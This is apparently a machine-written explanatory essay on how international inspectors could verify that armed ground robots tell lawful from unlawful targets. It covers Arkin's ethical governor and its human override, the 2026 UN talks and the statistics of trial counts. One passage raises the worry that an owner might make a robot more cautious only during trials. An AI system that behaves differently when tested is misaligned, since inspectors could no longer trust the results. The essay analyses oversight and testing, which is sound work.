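# Verifying Moral Discrimination in Battlefield Robots, and Re-verifying It After Software Updates

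## The claim, the rules of war and who checks weapons today

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Armed forces have had simple ones for decades and have used them mostly against missiles, radars and warships. Robots that fight on land, among people, raise a harder problem because they will meet civilians and surrendering soldiers as well as enemies. Some developers and governments say engineers can build such robots to tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. It remains an open question in arms control whether international inspectors could test that claim, and whether a passed test would still mean anything after the next software update.

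In a hypothetical case, a state sends an armed robot on tracks to patrol a contested town. It declares that the robot fires on enemy fighters but not on civilians or surrendering soldiers. It may also say that the robot carries an "ethical governor", a software layer that blocks any attack that would break coded rules of war. Neighbouring states doubt this and ask a treaty body to confirm it. The disputed ability is moral discrimination, which means telling whom the robot may attack and holding fire when an attack would be unlawful or wrong.

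The treaty body's inspectors would first have to establish exactly what the state has claimed, then devise trials and check that the robot on the test range runs the same software as the robots in the town. Some weeks later the manufacturer sends out a new version, meaning a new build of the software with its own target data, settings and learned weights (the numbers a neural network acquires in training). The inspectors must then decide whether to re-verify the robot, which means repeating all or part of this work. No treaty body has done any of this for an autonomous weapon.

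### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The usual definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what the weapon does after someone switches it on. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, describes the mechanism in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*. Sensors measure heat, shape, movement, sound or radar echoes. The software or the fuse compares the readings with a "target profile", a general description such as the radar signature of one type of vehicle, and a match triggers the strike. The person who activated the weapon therefore does not know exactly what it will hit, when or where.

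A weapon can meet this definition without artificial intelligence. Landmines do, and so do missile interceptors and missiles that home in on radars, as Lundgren and Wood (2026) point out in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*. A drone whose remote pilot picks every target does not. According to the ICRC, almost all autonomous weapons other than mines are currently supervised by an operator who can intervene, and most of them are used where there are no civilians. If its owner trusted its judgement enough, the robot in the town would operate among civilians without that supervision.

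In September 2026 a United Nations expert group agreed on a definition close to the usual one but limited to weapons whose attacks can result in loss of life. Lundgren and Wood find it far too broad, since debris from an intercepted missile can also kill. According to a United Nations transcript of the last day, the group's chair explained that its members read the definition as covering what a system is capable of doing, whatever its designers meant it for. On that reading, a robot that its owner always steers by hand would still count if its software could also find and shoot people unaided.

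A recent attack shows how hard it can be for outsiders to apply such a definition. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone struck a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, killing three civilians. Citing a New York Times report, Elke Schwarz and Jessica Dorsey write in Asia Times that the drone had been programmed to fly to the station, and that an AI system chose the precise target by recognising it on the approach. They say the target was "probably" propane tanks. Their account leaves unclear whether the software could detect people nearby, or what the operators expected it to do about them.

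Even the label is open to argument. The chair's explanation excludes attacks on a specific group of targets that personnel have picked out, such as one enemy formation. Russia could say that its personnel had picked out the petrol station. A critic could answer that the software chose among the objects there, which is the function the definition covers. An outsider would need the mission settings and the drone's software to decide between them, and might not be able to recover either from the wreckage.

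### The rules the robot would have to keep

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, applies to autonomous weapons as to any other weapon. Three of its rules govern the conduct of an attack.

Distinction is the rule that attacks may be directed only at combatants and military objects, never at civilians. Civilians lose this protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and combatants gain protection when they are wounded, sick or surrendering. Suppose an enemy soldier comes round a corner, sees the robot, puts down his rifle and raises his hands. He is no longer a lawful target, though his uniform and face are the same. The robot has to detect the surrender and recognize that it protects him from attack.

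Objects raise a similar difficulty. A warship is a military objective by nature. A school becomes one only if soldiers use it as, say, a firing position, and may stop being one when they leave. The ICRC argues that a generalised target profile works well for the warship but poorly for the school.

Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. A robot may therefore identify its target correctly and still have to hold fire. Suppose a machine-gunner is on the ground floor of a block of flats, with families sheltering in the cellar. A shell that brings down the building is very hard to justify if he is covering an empty street, but the answer may differ if he is about to cut off the retreat of several hundred soldiers. The camera image is the same in both cases, but the military advantage of stopping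 him depends on the wider operation. Schwarz and Dorsey add that the judgement remains qualitative even if a military attaches numbers to it.

Precautions in attack are the steps that those who plan or decide on an attack must take, as far as is feasible, to spare civilians. These include checking the target, choosing the weapon and the timing, giving a warning, and calling off the attack if the facts change. For example, a row of ammunition trucks parked beside a market is a lawful target at noon, but if the market empties at three and the trucks are staying overnight, the attacker should wait. To follow this rule, a robot would have to hold off attacking a target it had correctly classified as lawful when a better moment was coming.

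All three duties rest on people. The ICRC counts an autonomous weapon's attack as beginning when a human activates it, since no human decides anything afterwards. So, in its view, the commander must be satisfied in advance that every strike the weapon might make will be lawful, wherever and whenever it is active. The ICRC thinks this is possible only under strict limits on targets, place and time. A state that claims moral discrimination for its robot is proposing to loosen those limits and let the robot decide cases the commander could not foresee. Confirming the claim would give the commander better grounds for relying on the robot without shifting any responsibility onto it, which is why the quality of the confirmation matters.

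### Who checks weapons now

People who work on weapons use "verification" for three largely unrelated activities. In arms control, outsiders verify that a state keeps a treaty, or that what it says about a weapon is true. Software engineers verify a program by showing, through tests or mathematical proof, that it meets its specification. Commanders verify targets. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to make sure that the targets are not civilians.

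Success in one of these does not guarantee success in the others. Engineers can prove that a robot meets a specification that misstates the law, and a commander can study a target carefully while knowing nothing about the robot's code. Reserving "verification" for the outsiders' check and calling the engineers' work testing or proof avoids confusion.

States check their own autonomous weapons at present, with no outside checks. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article sets no method for this legal review and doesn't require states to share the result, and they rarely publish their reviews. The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility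 Retained* (2026) describes the main American rulebook for autonomous weapons, Defense Department Directive 3000.09, which also requires realistic testing and rigorous software checks.

Conscientious reviewers can hold a weapon to a strict standard. The law forbids weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, and the ICRC takes this to mean that an autonomous weapon must be capable of being used lawfully in all normal or expected circumstances. In the ICRC's view, a weapon fails if the reviewers cannot understand, predict or explain what it will do. But the reviewers work for the government that wants the weapon, and the neighbours of the state with the tracked robot would probably get only an assurance that a review had taken place.

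Some governments want to keep it that way. Turkey, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, recorded two reservations on the last day of the September talks. It said that each state conducts legal reviews under its own obligations, and that nothing in the group's text should oblige anyone to share source code or training data. Inspectors would want to see both the source code and the training data for the robot in the town.

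Chemical weapons have had closer scrutiny. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 created a standing organisation in The Hague, whose inspectors visit declared stores and factories, compare stocks with declarations and take samples. In 2023 it confirmed the destruction of the last declared stockpile. By contrast, a 1995 protocol bans lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, but nobody inspects for them. That ban can rely on the visible results of a breach, because a series of soldiers with burnt retinas would be hard to explain in any other way. A civilian shot by a robot is much weaker evidence of how well the robot discriminates. The law tolerates some incidental deaths and some honest mistakes, so a single death cannot show whether the robot discriminates badly or faced a case that a careful soldier would also have got wrong.

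### Where the diplomacy stands

Governments discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the 1980 treaty that includes the blinding-laser protocol. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. An inspection clause would therefore need the consent of the states whose robots would be inspected.

The convention's expert group adopted its final report in September 2026, after three years of work. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised the contents a few days later, in a session that the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcribes. The report sets out "elements" of a possible instrument:

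- a definition of lethal autonomous weapons
- a statement that the law of war applies to them
- a requirement of control and human judgement
- measures to reduce risk over a weapon's life cycle
- measures on responsibility and accountability

His summary does not mention international inspection, and the elements are not binding. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced deletions and far-reaching changes at the last minute. France and the United States listed the review of modified weapons among the unsettled issues.

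The parties met again in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the elements. They announced a compromise at 4:30 a.m. on Saturday the 21st, after what KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026) describes as a scramble for any result. The expert group will develop an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and in 2028 it is to recommend whether that instrument should be binding, Anews reports. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations rejected the word "negotiate" in the mandate, so the conference settled for "develop".

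Most governments had wanted more. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted over 95 states speaking in favor of a treaty during the conference. In October, 163 states had backed a resolution calling for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee, according to a second Anews report. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed that the conference open talks on rules to limit killing by machines without human control, but the effort failed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

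The United States holds that existing law requires human judgement where it matters and that no single standard of control could fit every weapon and mission. It offered five years of discussion on optional guidelines. Russia also sees no convincing case for new restrictions and would let each state decide what form human control takes. It told the September session that autonomous weapons have big advantages and can reduce the kind of harm the law of war is meant to limit. This is close to the claim about the robot in the town, but Russia proposed no way for others to check it.

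The Red Cross wants a binding treaty that would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and all those that target people. In a working paper for the September talks, the ICRC (2026) proposed limiting the rest to attacking objects that are military by nature. Under such a treaty, the tracked robot would be illegal however well it did in trials. The ICRC's legal adviser Georgia Hinds told KPBS that leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm crosses a moral line and is "not something that you can fix with better technology".

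## Turning a moral claim into requirements that can be tested

The Red Cross's objection would apply even to a robot that never made a mistake. Governments that reject the objection still have to say what their robot can do, and "it discriminates morally" is too vague for inspectors to measure. A testable requirement names an event, the response the robot must make, the conditions in which it must make it, and how often it may fail. For example, the robot must hold fire in at least a set number of every thousand encounters in which an enemy soldier within 100 metres drops his rifle and raises his hands in daylight. Some parts of the moral claim fit this form well, while others hardly fit it.

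### Four abilities in one claim

The tracked robot would need to detect a person, recognise that person's status, weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage, and call off an attack when the facts change. Inspectors can score an ability only if there is an agreed right answer.

Detection can be tested against a known fact. If inspectors disable the robot's gun and hide a volunteer behind a parked car, they know he is there and can check the robot's log to see whether its software registered him. They would have to agree on a few conventions, such as how much of his body must show before a miss counts as an error, but they could do that without arguing about ethics.

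A person's status is agreed in clear cases. Additional Protocol I protects an enemy who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, provided that he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. A soldier who lays down his rifle, raises both hands and stands still meets that test. If he raises one hand, keeps the rifle in the other and backs towards a doorway, he may be surrendering clumsily or stalling, and experienced officers could disagree about him. A wound does not settle a soldier's status either, because the law protects a man lying unconscious in the road but not a man with a bleeding leg who goes on shooting. Inspectors can script the clear cases and will know the answer because they wrote the script. Even a complete script may not settle the status of civilians who help the fighters.

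Judging civilian harm against military advantage requires predicting the harm and then weighing it against the advantage. The prediction concerns facts, such as how many people are in a building and what a given shell would do to them, so inspectors could check the robot's estimate against a layout they had arranged themselves. There is no agreed scale for the weighing. The committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the war crimes prosecutor in The Hague thought that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would be unlikely to assign the same relative values to military advantage and civilian injury. Inspectors could still test extreme cases, such as whether the robot would refuse to demolish a crowded block of flats to kill one sentry.

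It is easy to test whether a robot calls off an attack when the reason to stop is visible. If a child runs into the line of fire, the robot should stop, and the inspectors only have to agree on how quickly. But a camera can't detect some changes, such as a ceasefire that local commanders have just agreed. The robot can learn of the ceasefire only by radio, so the test would measure its communications link rather than its judgement.

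### Inside the ethical governor

The best-known attempt to build these abilities into a weapon is the ethical governor of Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology. His project, with money from the US Army, ran until about 2010. The governor sits between the weapon and the software that controls the robot's behaviour. When the control software proposes to fire, the governor lets the command through or blocks it. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, describe how it does so:

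1. **Perception.** Software turns sensor readings and mission data into statements such as "the target is an identified enemy" or "the target is close to a hospital". If the identification falls short of a preset certainty, the robot may not attack, though it can move to get a better look.
2. **Prohibitions.** The governor compares these statements with coded prohibitions, which programmers derive from the law of war and from the rules of engagement (a force's own orders on when it may shoot). A single match blocks the attack.
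3. **Obligations.** At least one coded order must also require the attack, for instance an instruction to engage enemy convoys in a certain zone. An attack that is merely permissible does not go ahead.
4. **Collateral damage.** The software searches the available weapons, firing patterns and release points for a combination likely to destroy the target with the least harm to civilians. It then compares that harm with the military importance of the target. If every combination does too much harm, the governor blocks the attack.

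The weapon stays locked unless every check supports an attack. If an identified enemy has surrendered or is wounded, the robot sends friendly troops a request to take him prisoner.

A human can override the governor's decision to permit or block an attack. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, model the override as an "exclusive or", meaning that it reverses whichever decision the governor made. One operator can stop an attack immediately, but forcing an attack that the governor has blocked requires two authorised people, who must first read an explanation of each rule they are about to break. The system then reports the event to military lawyers and international authorities, which would give outsiders a report to check. Arkin and colleagues nonetheless advise against forced attacks in general and suggest that designers might leave the option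 out, so that the robot could err only by not firing.

Taken literally, the exclusive "or" would make two refusals cancel out. If an operator pressed stop just as new data changed the governor's output to no, the weapon could fire unless the two-person rule caught the case. Inspectors would want to test this on the range.

Arkin's group tested the governor on simulated drones whose control software ordered an attack on any enemy it identified. One scenario was based on a 2006 incident in which American forces declined to bomb Taliban fighters at a funeral. The simulated drone found enemy fighters in a cemetery inside its permitted zone. The governor blocked the attack under a prohibition on attacks near cultural landmarks and reported the reason. In another scenario, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor rejected bomb-release points that would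 have damaged either building, found one that spared both but might kill the people in the taxi, and allowed the attack.

A scenario with a wounded man is closer to the case of the tracked robot, but it did not involve the governor. It re-enacted footage of an American helicopter crew who shot three men planting a bomb and then received an order to kill the survivor. The software under test was a "responsibility adviser", a series of screens that an operator must read and accept before a mission. A team member posed as a new user, and the adviser displayed the right rules about prisoners and the wounded, but no simulated robot had to recognize that the man was wounded.

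In these runs, the coded rules gave the intended result when the information they received was accurate. The runs could not measure how often that information would be accurate, because the research assumed that targets were identified correctly. Arkin and colleagues concede that correct identification was beyond the state of the art in most situations.

The software also had a variable called "guilt", which rose when an attack did more damage than the software had predicted. As it rose, the robot lost access to its weapons for the rest of the mission, starting with the most destructive. The robot could therefore respond differently to the same scene depending on what had happened earlier in the mission, so inspectors would have to control its recent history as well as the scene.

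### Arkin, Sharkey and the comparison with soldiers

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin argues that robots could behave better than human soldiers, though he does not expect them to be perfect. A robot need not protect itself, so it can wait in a doubtful case where a frightened soldier would shoot. It feels no anger over a dead friend, and it can combine data from more sensors, faster than a person could. He adds that robots need not distort new information to fit prior expectations, as people do, which may have contributed to the American warship Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. This last point looks weaker now that weapons use learned image recognition, since a network trained mostly on images of armed men may be biased in a similar way.

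Arkin's evidence about soldiers comes mainly from a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq. About 10% of soldiers and marines reported mistreating non-combatants, and 17% agreed that all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents. Fewer than half said they would report a team member for unethical behaviour. The survey makes a strong case that people fall short of the law. But "mistreating" meant needlessly damaging property or hitting or kicking someone, and none of the figures he quotes gives the rate at which soldiers shoot people trying to surrender, which would be needed for a comparison with the tracked robot.

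Noel Sharkey, a British computer scientist, replied in the same journal in 2010 that machines lack the means to discriminate. Sensors may find a human shape without revealing whether it belongs to a fighter in civilian clothes or a shopkeeper. Nor do the treaties define a civilian in terms that a programmer could use, since Protocol I describes civilians as the people who are not combatants. Soldiers get round this with common sense about what people are doing and why, which Sharkey thought robots did not have. Early experience gave him some support. Automatic guns had finished a trial in the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas, but discrimination was "hardly their forte", according to Discover's *How Does a Terminator Know When to Not Terminate?*

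Arkin's defenders answer that feasibility is a question for research, and that the difficulty depends on the task. Dakota Digital Academy's *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* gives the example of a large red cross on a hospital roof, which software can recognise fairly easily. This is a fair answer to a claim that machines could never discriminate. Image recognition has also improved greatly since 2010, which weakens Sharkey's point about sensors. The improvement weakens his point about definitions much less, because a sharper picture of a man carrying a box does not show whether carrying it makes him a lawful target.

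Arkin's own list of "daunting problems" overlaps with Sharkey's criticism. It includes turning treaties into a form that machines can use, and building perception that can tell combatants from non-combatants. Engineers would also have to guarantee that the robot's behaviour stays within its ethical limits, adjust the rules safely after a violation, and make clear who is responsible for what. In this article, Arkin says it is too early to know whether the venture will succeed.

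Arkin has also kept the governor's intended use narrow. He told Weng (2017), in the interview *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, that his team never tried to code all the laws of war, only those relevant to a particular task, such as clearing a building or countering snipers. He would restrict the robots to high-intensity combat between states and keep them out of counter-insurgency. A robot patrolling among the residents of a contested town looks uncomfortably like the counter-insurgency use he rules out. He also told Weng that the prototype was never meant for the field, and he told the technology writer Paul Hyman that the Pentagon gives "little or no feedback" on finished projects. The governor is therefore useful to inspectors mainly as a detailed design, because it has no performance record they could use as a benchmark.

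### What the coded rules leave open

The cemetery rule shows how much a law can change when someone turns it into code. Its text, as the programmers recorded it, forbids attacks on cultural property. The logical formula that the governor evaluates forbids attacks on any identified target near a cultural landmark. The formula is stricter because it also forbids attacks on fighters beside a monument, who are not themselves cultural property. Here the change protects civilians, but a different change could endanger them. Someone also has to decide how many metres count as "near", and the treaties give no figure.

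A rule against shooting people who surrender is simple to write: if the target has surrendered, do not fire. Engineers might prove mathematically that the governor always follows it. The hard part is deciding when the software should record that the target has surrendered. If the robot misclassifies a white shirt on a stick as a weapon, it won't record a surrender, and it can kill the man holding the stick even though the governor has followed the rule.

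Better cameras would reduce that kind of error, but they would help less with terms whose meaning is disputed. The most troublesome is "direct participation in hostilities", the conduct for which civilians lose their protection. In its 2009 guidance, the ICRC asks whether an act is likely to cause a certain level of harm, whether it causes that harm directly, and whether it is designed to help one side at the other's expense. The last question is judged by the act's objective purpose, not the person's state of mind. Under this guidance, a civilian who drives ammunition to a firing position at the front is almost certainly participating directly, while one who drives it from a factory to a port is not, even though the truck, driver and crates may look identical. A programmer could write all three questions into the governor, but to answer them the robot would need information about where the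 truck was going and what part the delivery played in the fighting.

In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sari (2026), a professor of international law at Exeter, divides the legal duty to verify a target into four tasks: gathering information about it, assessing how reliable that information is, deciding its legal category, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that decision covers. He calls the last task individuation. When a person picks a specific target in advance, people can finish all four tasks before launch. When the weapon picks the target, people can settle only the legal category, the target profile and the certainty required for a match before launch, and the weapon gathers information, assesses it and individuates.

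Weapons differ in how much of the discrimination they do themselves. Harpy, an Israeli weapon that circles over an area and dives on enemy radars, recognises its target by the radar emission, which is also the feature that puts the target in the legal category. It strikes as soon as it has a match. The SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb, compares a camera image with learned characteristics of a type of target. Sari argues that if a force sent such a weapon to search for vehicles, it would rely on visual features as proxies for the legally relevant ones, and its reliability would depend on how good those proxies were. Raised hands are a similar proxy for surrender. They usually accompany it, but a man may surrender by lying face down, or raise his arms to signal to a mortar crew.

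Sari's analysis conflicts with the Red Cross's view that the commander must be satisfied about every possible strike when switching the weapon on. He replies that there is no particular object to classify at that moment. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), his shorter version of the argument, points out that knowing mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets does not tell people whether the object a sensor later finds is a launcher or an ice-cream van. He concludes that the law must allow machines to carry out parts of the legal assessment, while the people who use them remain bound by the law. The Red Cross could answer that its strict limits on targets, place and time exist to keep civilian vehicles out of the weapon's path.

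Inspectors can use Sari's division of tasks without taking sides. They can review the target profile and the certainty setting on paper and ask lawyers whether these match the law. They have to test the weapon's own tasks by watching it perform them.

Sari's analysis also suggests three ways to handle proportionality, which he says almost everyone regards as too hard for current systems. The weapon could hand the decision back to a person, which would slow it down. It could make the judgement itself, which he thinks is beyond present technology. Or it could break off whenever an attack would put civilians or civilian property at risk. Breaking off would make the inspectors' job much easier, because they could test whether the robot detects, for example, a family in a cellar and holds fire, instead of trying to score a proportionality judgement, which nobody can do. Sari warns that it would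 also severely limit the weapon's usefulness. The robot might seldom fire in a town, where almost every shot endangers somebody's house.

### Choosing a pass mark

Even a well-defined requirement needs a pass mark, and the law does not set one. States disagree about how sure an attacker must be. In Sari's comparison, Norway requires that a target be more likely lawful than not, while France and Spain require reasonable certainty. The British manual gives a target the benefit of the doubt only where the doubt is substantial, and the United States requires an honest belief that rests on more than speculation. Sari thinks any fixed threshold is a mistake, because the certainty an attacker needs depends on what is at stake.

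None of these standards would translate directly into a test score, because they describe how confident an attacker must be in a single decision, while a test measures how often a robot is wrong over many decisions. For example, a force that followed the Norwegian standard would be wrong in nearly half its attacks only if almost every target were a borderline case.

The simplest pass mark is a fixed error rate, such as one wrongful attack in 1,000 encounters. The same rate would apply to every state, and inspectors would only have to measure the robot. But negotiators would have to choose the rate, and it means little without a description of the encounters. One failure in 1,000 clear surrenders on a sunny test range may be worse than one in 100 at night in smoke. A robot that never fires would also pass, so inspectors should also record how often the robot attacks lawful targets, to check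 that its owner has not made it more cautious just for the trial.

In 2024 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, launched a programme called ASIMOV, short for Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values. The programme set out to develop benchmarks for how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous system is to handle it. If several states accepted the same difficulty scale, inspectors could compare trials held in different places. DARPA's launch announcements gave no scores for any weapon and no pass mark.

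A second possible pass mark is parity with trained soldiers. Dakota Digital Academy endorses a slightly stricter version, which it attributes to Arkin: a robot should perform above the level of the average human soldier. A robot that makes fewer wrongful attacks than the troops it replaces would save lives. But to set the mark, inspectors would need to put soldiers through the same trials, and soldiers on a range know that nobody is going to kill them. They would probably be calmer and more careful there than in the town, which would set the mark too high. The mark would also depend on whose soldiers took part. If a poorly trained group shot at one surrendering figure in 50, parity would let the robot do so 20 times in 1,000.

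A robot could match soldiers' average error rate and still be more dangerous to a particular enemy unit. Soldiers' mistakes vary from one soldier to another, but robots running the same software version are likely to make the same mistakes. If that version mistakes a white shirt on a stick for a weapon, the whole fleet may do so, and everyone in a unit that tries to surrender that way could be killed.

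Agreement with a panel of lawyers is a third option, and it is the closest to how people assess real attacks. It could cover cases that a script cannot settle, such as the ammunition driver. But it measures only agreement, and the lawyers may disagree with one another. If nine lawyers split five to four, a robot whose decision matches the minority's has hardly made an error. The panel would also have to judge each case on the information reasonably available at the time. Using a clear overhead video would hold the robot to facts it could not have known, but using only the robot's own data would excuse poor sensors. The state with the robot and its suspicious neighbours would also each want to choose the lawyers.

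A fixed rate seems most workable for surrender, because inspectors can stage an encounter in which the person's status is beyond dispute. A panel would still be useful beforehand to discard any script its members disagree on. Results from soldiers could help negotiators decide what rate is reasonable.

### The worked example: a robot that must spare people who surrender

Requirements also have to suit the weapon. Dakota Digital Academy points out that a missile used against armoured vehicles may only need to tell tanks from passenger cars, while an autonomous sentry at a checkpoint needs to make much finer distinctions. It proposes detailed specifications for each kind of ability, along with demonstrations in realistic scenarios, so that states would not have to reveal their designs. Each state would certify its own weapons, which would leave the neighbours in the hypothetical case with little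 more than they have now, but international inspectors could use the same kind of specification.

Suppose the owner of the tracked robot claims that it will attack a surrendering person in at most 1 of 1,000 encounters. This figure is illustrative and does not come from a treaty or military standard. An encounter begins when an enemy fighter within range of the robot's sensors and gun clearly surrenders, in a way the panel has accepted. The robot fails if it fires at that person after an agreed reaction time, which allows for a shot already under way. The robot must use the same certainty settings in the trial as in the town.

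The owner claims this performance for 40 combinations of operating conditions, meaning the terrain, weather, targets, civilians and enemy behaviour for which a test result is supposed to hold. For example, the 40 could combine five kinds of visibility (clear daylight, dusk, darkness, heavy rain and smoke), four settings (an open street, a doorway, a crowded market and rubble) and two situations (the person surrenders alone, or beside comrades who keep fighting).

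The limit applies to each combination separately, because a good average could hide a deadly weakness. Suppose the robot shot one in 50 people who surrendered amid smoke and rubble while their comrades kept fighting, but never failed in any other combination. If there were 40 equally common combinations, its average would be 1 in 2,000, comfortably within the limit. Yet fighters who surrendered in those conditions would face 20 times the risk that the owner had promised.

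## How many tests are needed, and what passing them shows

To test the limit of 1 failure in 1,000, inspectors would have to stage about 3,000 surrenders in each combination of conditions and see the robot hold fire every time. A thousand would be too few, because a robot that shoots an average of one in every 1,000 surrendering people still has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 encounters without a failure.

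### Why 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 trials

Call the robot's true failure rate in one combination p. Suppose also that the trials are independent, meaning that a failure in one makes a failure in another neither more nor less likely. The robot then passes a single trial with probability 1 − p, and n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Inspectors want n to be so large that a robot at the limit would seldom pass by luck. By convention "seldom" means 5% of the time, so they solve

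(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p).

For p = 0.001, inspectors need 2,995 clean trials. The required number, n, is about 3/p, because ln 0.05 is very nearly −3 and, when p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. Equivalently, n clean trials put a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021), a study of driverless cars, gives the multiplier, rounded to 3 here, as 2.99 for 95% confidence and 9.21 for 99.99%. At 99.99% confidence and p = 0.001, inspectors would need about 9,200 clean trials in each combination.

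The 95% confidence level describes the test procedure, under which about one in 20 robots exactly at the limit would pass. It does not mean that this particular robot has a 95% probability of meeting the limit. That probability would also depend on what the inspectors knew about the robot beforehand.

A single failure does not prove that the robot exceeds the limit, but a test that allows one failure needs more trials. The inspectors need about 4,700 to ensure that a robot exactly at the limit would have only a 5% chance of finishing with one failure or none. They also have to choose the rule before they start. If they planned 3,000 trials, saw a failure and then continued to 4,700, a robot at the limit could pass either with no failures in 3,000 trials or with one in 4,700, and its chance of passing would rise to nearly 8%.

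Testing one version of the software with 3,000 trials for each of the owner's 40 combinations would take 120,000 trials. At ten minutes per trial, one test range working eight hours every day would need almost seven years, and ten ranges would need about 250 days.

Demanding a perfect score would also reject very good robots. A robot that fails only once in 10,000 encounters is ten times better than its owner claims, but it would probably fail about 12 times in 120,000 trials. Allowing a few failures in each combination makes the test fairer and longer:

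| Failures allowed in each combination | Trials in each combination | Trials in all 40 | Chance that a robot failing once in 10,000 passes all 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 120,000 | less than 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 | 188,000 | 3% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 252,000 | 35% |
| 4 | 9,150 | 366,000 | 90% |

In every row, a robot that breaks the limit in even one combination has at most a 5% chance of passing in that combination, and so at most a 5% chance of passing overall. A state that trusted its robot might therefore ask for the longer trial, because the robot would almost certainly fail the shorter one.

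### What pooling the conditions would save

Inspectors could instead spread 3,000 trials evenly over the 40 combinations, 75 in each, and pool the results. That would cut the number of trials by a factor of 40. If the robot never failed, they could conclude that its average failure rate was below 1 in 1,000, provided that the mix of conditions on the range matched the mix in the town. For any one combination, 75 trials without a failure would show only that the rate was below about 1 in 25. Inspectors could apply the average to each combination only if they assumed that the robot fails about equally often in all of them.

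That assumption could hide a robot that shoots one in 50 people who surrender amid smoke and rubble while their comrades fight on, but makes no other errors. Such a robot would have a 22% chance of a perfect score in the pooled trial, but almost no chance of one in 3,000 trials run only under those conditions.

Two compromises would reduce the number of trials. Inspectors could assume that smoke adds the same risk in every setting and rubble the same risk in all weathers, and estimate a few separate effects instead of 40 rates. This would miss a weakness that arises only from a combination, for instance when rubble hides a man's legs and smoke hides his hands. The owner could also seek certification for fewer conditions. A robot certified only for clear daylight in an open street would have two combinations left and need 6,000 clean trials. Such narrow claims have a good precedent. Conroy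 (2024), in *Spotlight Panel on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, told a Red Cross conference that autonomous weapons can be highly reliable within a narrow range of lawful behaviour, and gave the automatic guns that defend warships as an example.

An average can hide large differences between places, as it does for driverless taxis. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the research body of American car insurers, studied about 50 million driverless miles by the taxi company Waymo in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Waymo's crash rate was 68% below that of human drivers overall, but city results ranged from 76% below in Phoenix to 4% above in Austin, with San Francisco at 35% below. The Austin sample was small, so that result may have been due to chance. Waymo's own figures, which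 run to June 2026 and count injury crashes, put its Austin rate 84% below the human one. Separate results for each city can reveal a weakness that the average hides, but they are much noisier until the cars have driven enough miles in each.

### Aircraft software and driverless cars

In 1993, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, and separately Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, showed how quickly this kind of testing becomes impossible as the limit gets stricter. Aviation engineers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. By the 3/n rule, showing this through testing would take three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years on a single machine. Butler and Finelli also considered a common workaround, in which separate teams write several versions of a program and the system takes a vote among their outputs. Engineers can multiply the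 versions' failure rates only if the versions fail independently, and at such low rates they cannot establish that by testing either.

Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that if an assessor starts with no view about a system's failure rate, and the system then runs for some time without failing, it has only about an even chance of running that long again without failing. So after 3,000 surrenders in which the robot shot no one, such an assessor should put the chance that it will shoot someone in the next 3,000 at about even. This doesn't contradict the upper bound, since a robot whose failure rate is well below the bound can easily fail once in 3,000 encounters.

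One failure in 1,000 encounters is a lenient limit by aviation standards, and inspectors could test it only because it is lenient. If negotiators required one in a million, the 40 combinations would need 120 million trials without a failure.

Kalra and Paddock did the same calculation for road deaths in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report. They started from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. Showing that the cars are 20% safer than people, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. They concluded that test driving alone could not establish the cars' safety before they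 went on sale.

The mileage has since proved less of an obstacle than it looked. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, less than a week's driving short of RAND's 275 million. Waymo reports a rate of crashes with serious injuries or deaths 95% below the human benchmark, and a difference that large takes far fewer miles to detect than one of 20%. But Waymo gathered those miles in commercial service, after release. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (September 2026) reports that the company still had too few miles to assess fatal crashes separately.

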